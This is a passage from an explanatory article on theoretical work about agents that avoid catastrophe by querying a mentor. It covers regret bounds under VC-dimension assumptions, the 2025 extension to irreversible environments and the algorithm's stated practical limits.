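This assumption alone is not enough. For any algorithm that asks the mentor at a vanishing fraction of steps, the worst-case regret goes to 1, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to tell which action is safe in the next.

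Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 queries. The agent knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses wrongly in about half of the others, which amounts to about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.000025, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

For a positive result, the mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have finite VC dimension, which means that its policies can produce every possible combination of actions only on sets of inputs up to some fixed size. The probability of any range of inputs must also never exceed a fixed multiple of its probability under a uniform distribution. (A stricter condition on the class, finite Littlestone dimension, allows arbitrary inputs.) If inputs have n dimensions,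 total regret is then at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T, and the number of queries is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · log T.

### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

The 2025 paper extends this work to an agent that also has to earn reward, in processes with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. It measures regret by comparing separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point. If the agent is in hell while its mentor is in heaven, the agent's regret therefore grows with every step.

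The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict the mentor's action from answers to queries made at random times. Before taking the predicted action, the agent checks whether it has seen the mentor take that action in a state within a distance ε of the current one. If not, it asks the mentor what to do and follows the answer. In the heaven-and-hell problem, the agent has never seen the starting state, so it asks and follows the mentor to heaven.

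With ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), each mistake adds at most L · T^(−1/(n+1)) to the risk. The number of mistakes is at most of order T^(1/(2n+2)) · log T, so the total added risk goes to zero. The proof then splits regret into two losses: the agent may reach worse states than the mentor does, and it may act worse than the mentor would in the states it reaches. Together these are at most about T times the added risk. Both the regret and the number of queries are therefore at most of order

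T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from a logarithm in the regret and factors that depend on L, the mentor's class and the spread of the states. This grows more slowly than T, but only just if the states have many dimensions. The table ignores those factors.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Share of steps with queries at T = 1,000,000 | T needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3.2% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10^12 |
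| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10^404 |

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for such processes with infinitely many states. They compare it with a 2019 result by Kosoy for finitely many states. Kosoy's agent can approach optimal reward even with a suboptimal mentor, if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The newer agent only approaches the mentor's performance, so it will be reckless if the mentor is.

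They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly. This amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, which is still an unsolved problem. They suggest that an initial set of data could greatly reduce the number of queries. They would also like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from bad but survivable experiences, as a person might after serious food poisoning.

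The result does not extend to a universal agent whose mentor could follow any computable policy. The class of computable policies has infinite VC dimension because, for any finite set of situations and any choice of actions in them, some program produces those actions. Mentee can learn from such a mentor, but its guarantee does not account for any harm Mentee has already done to its own prospects.
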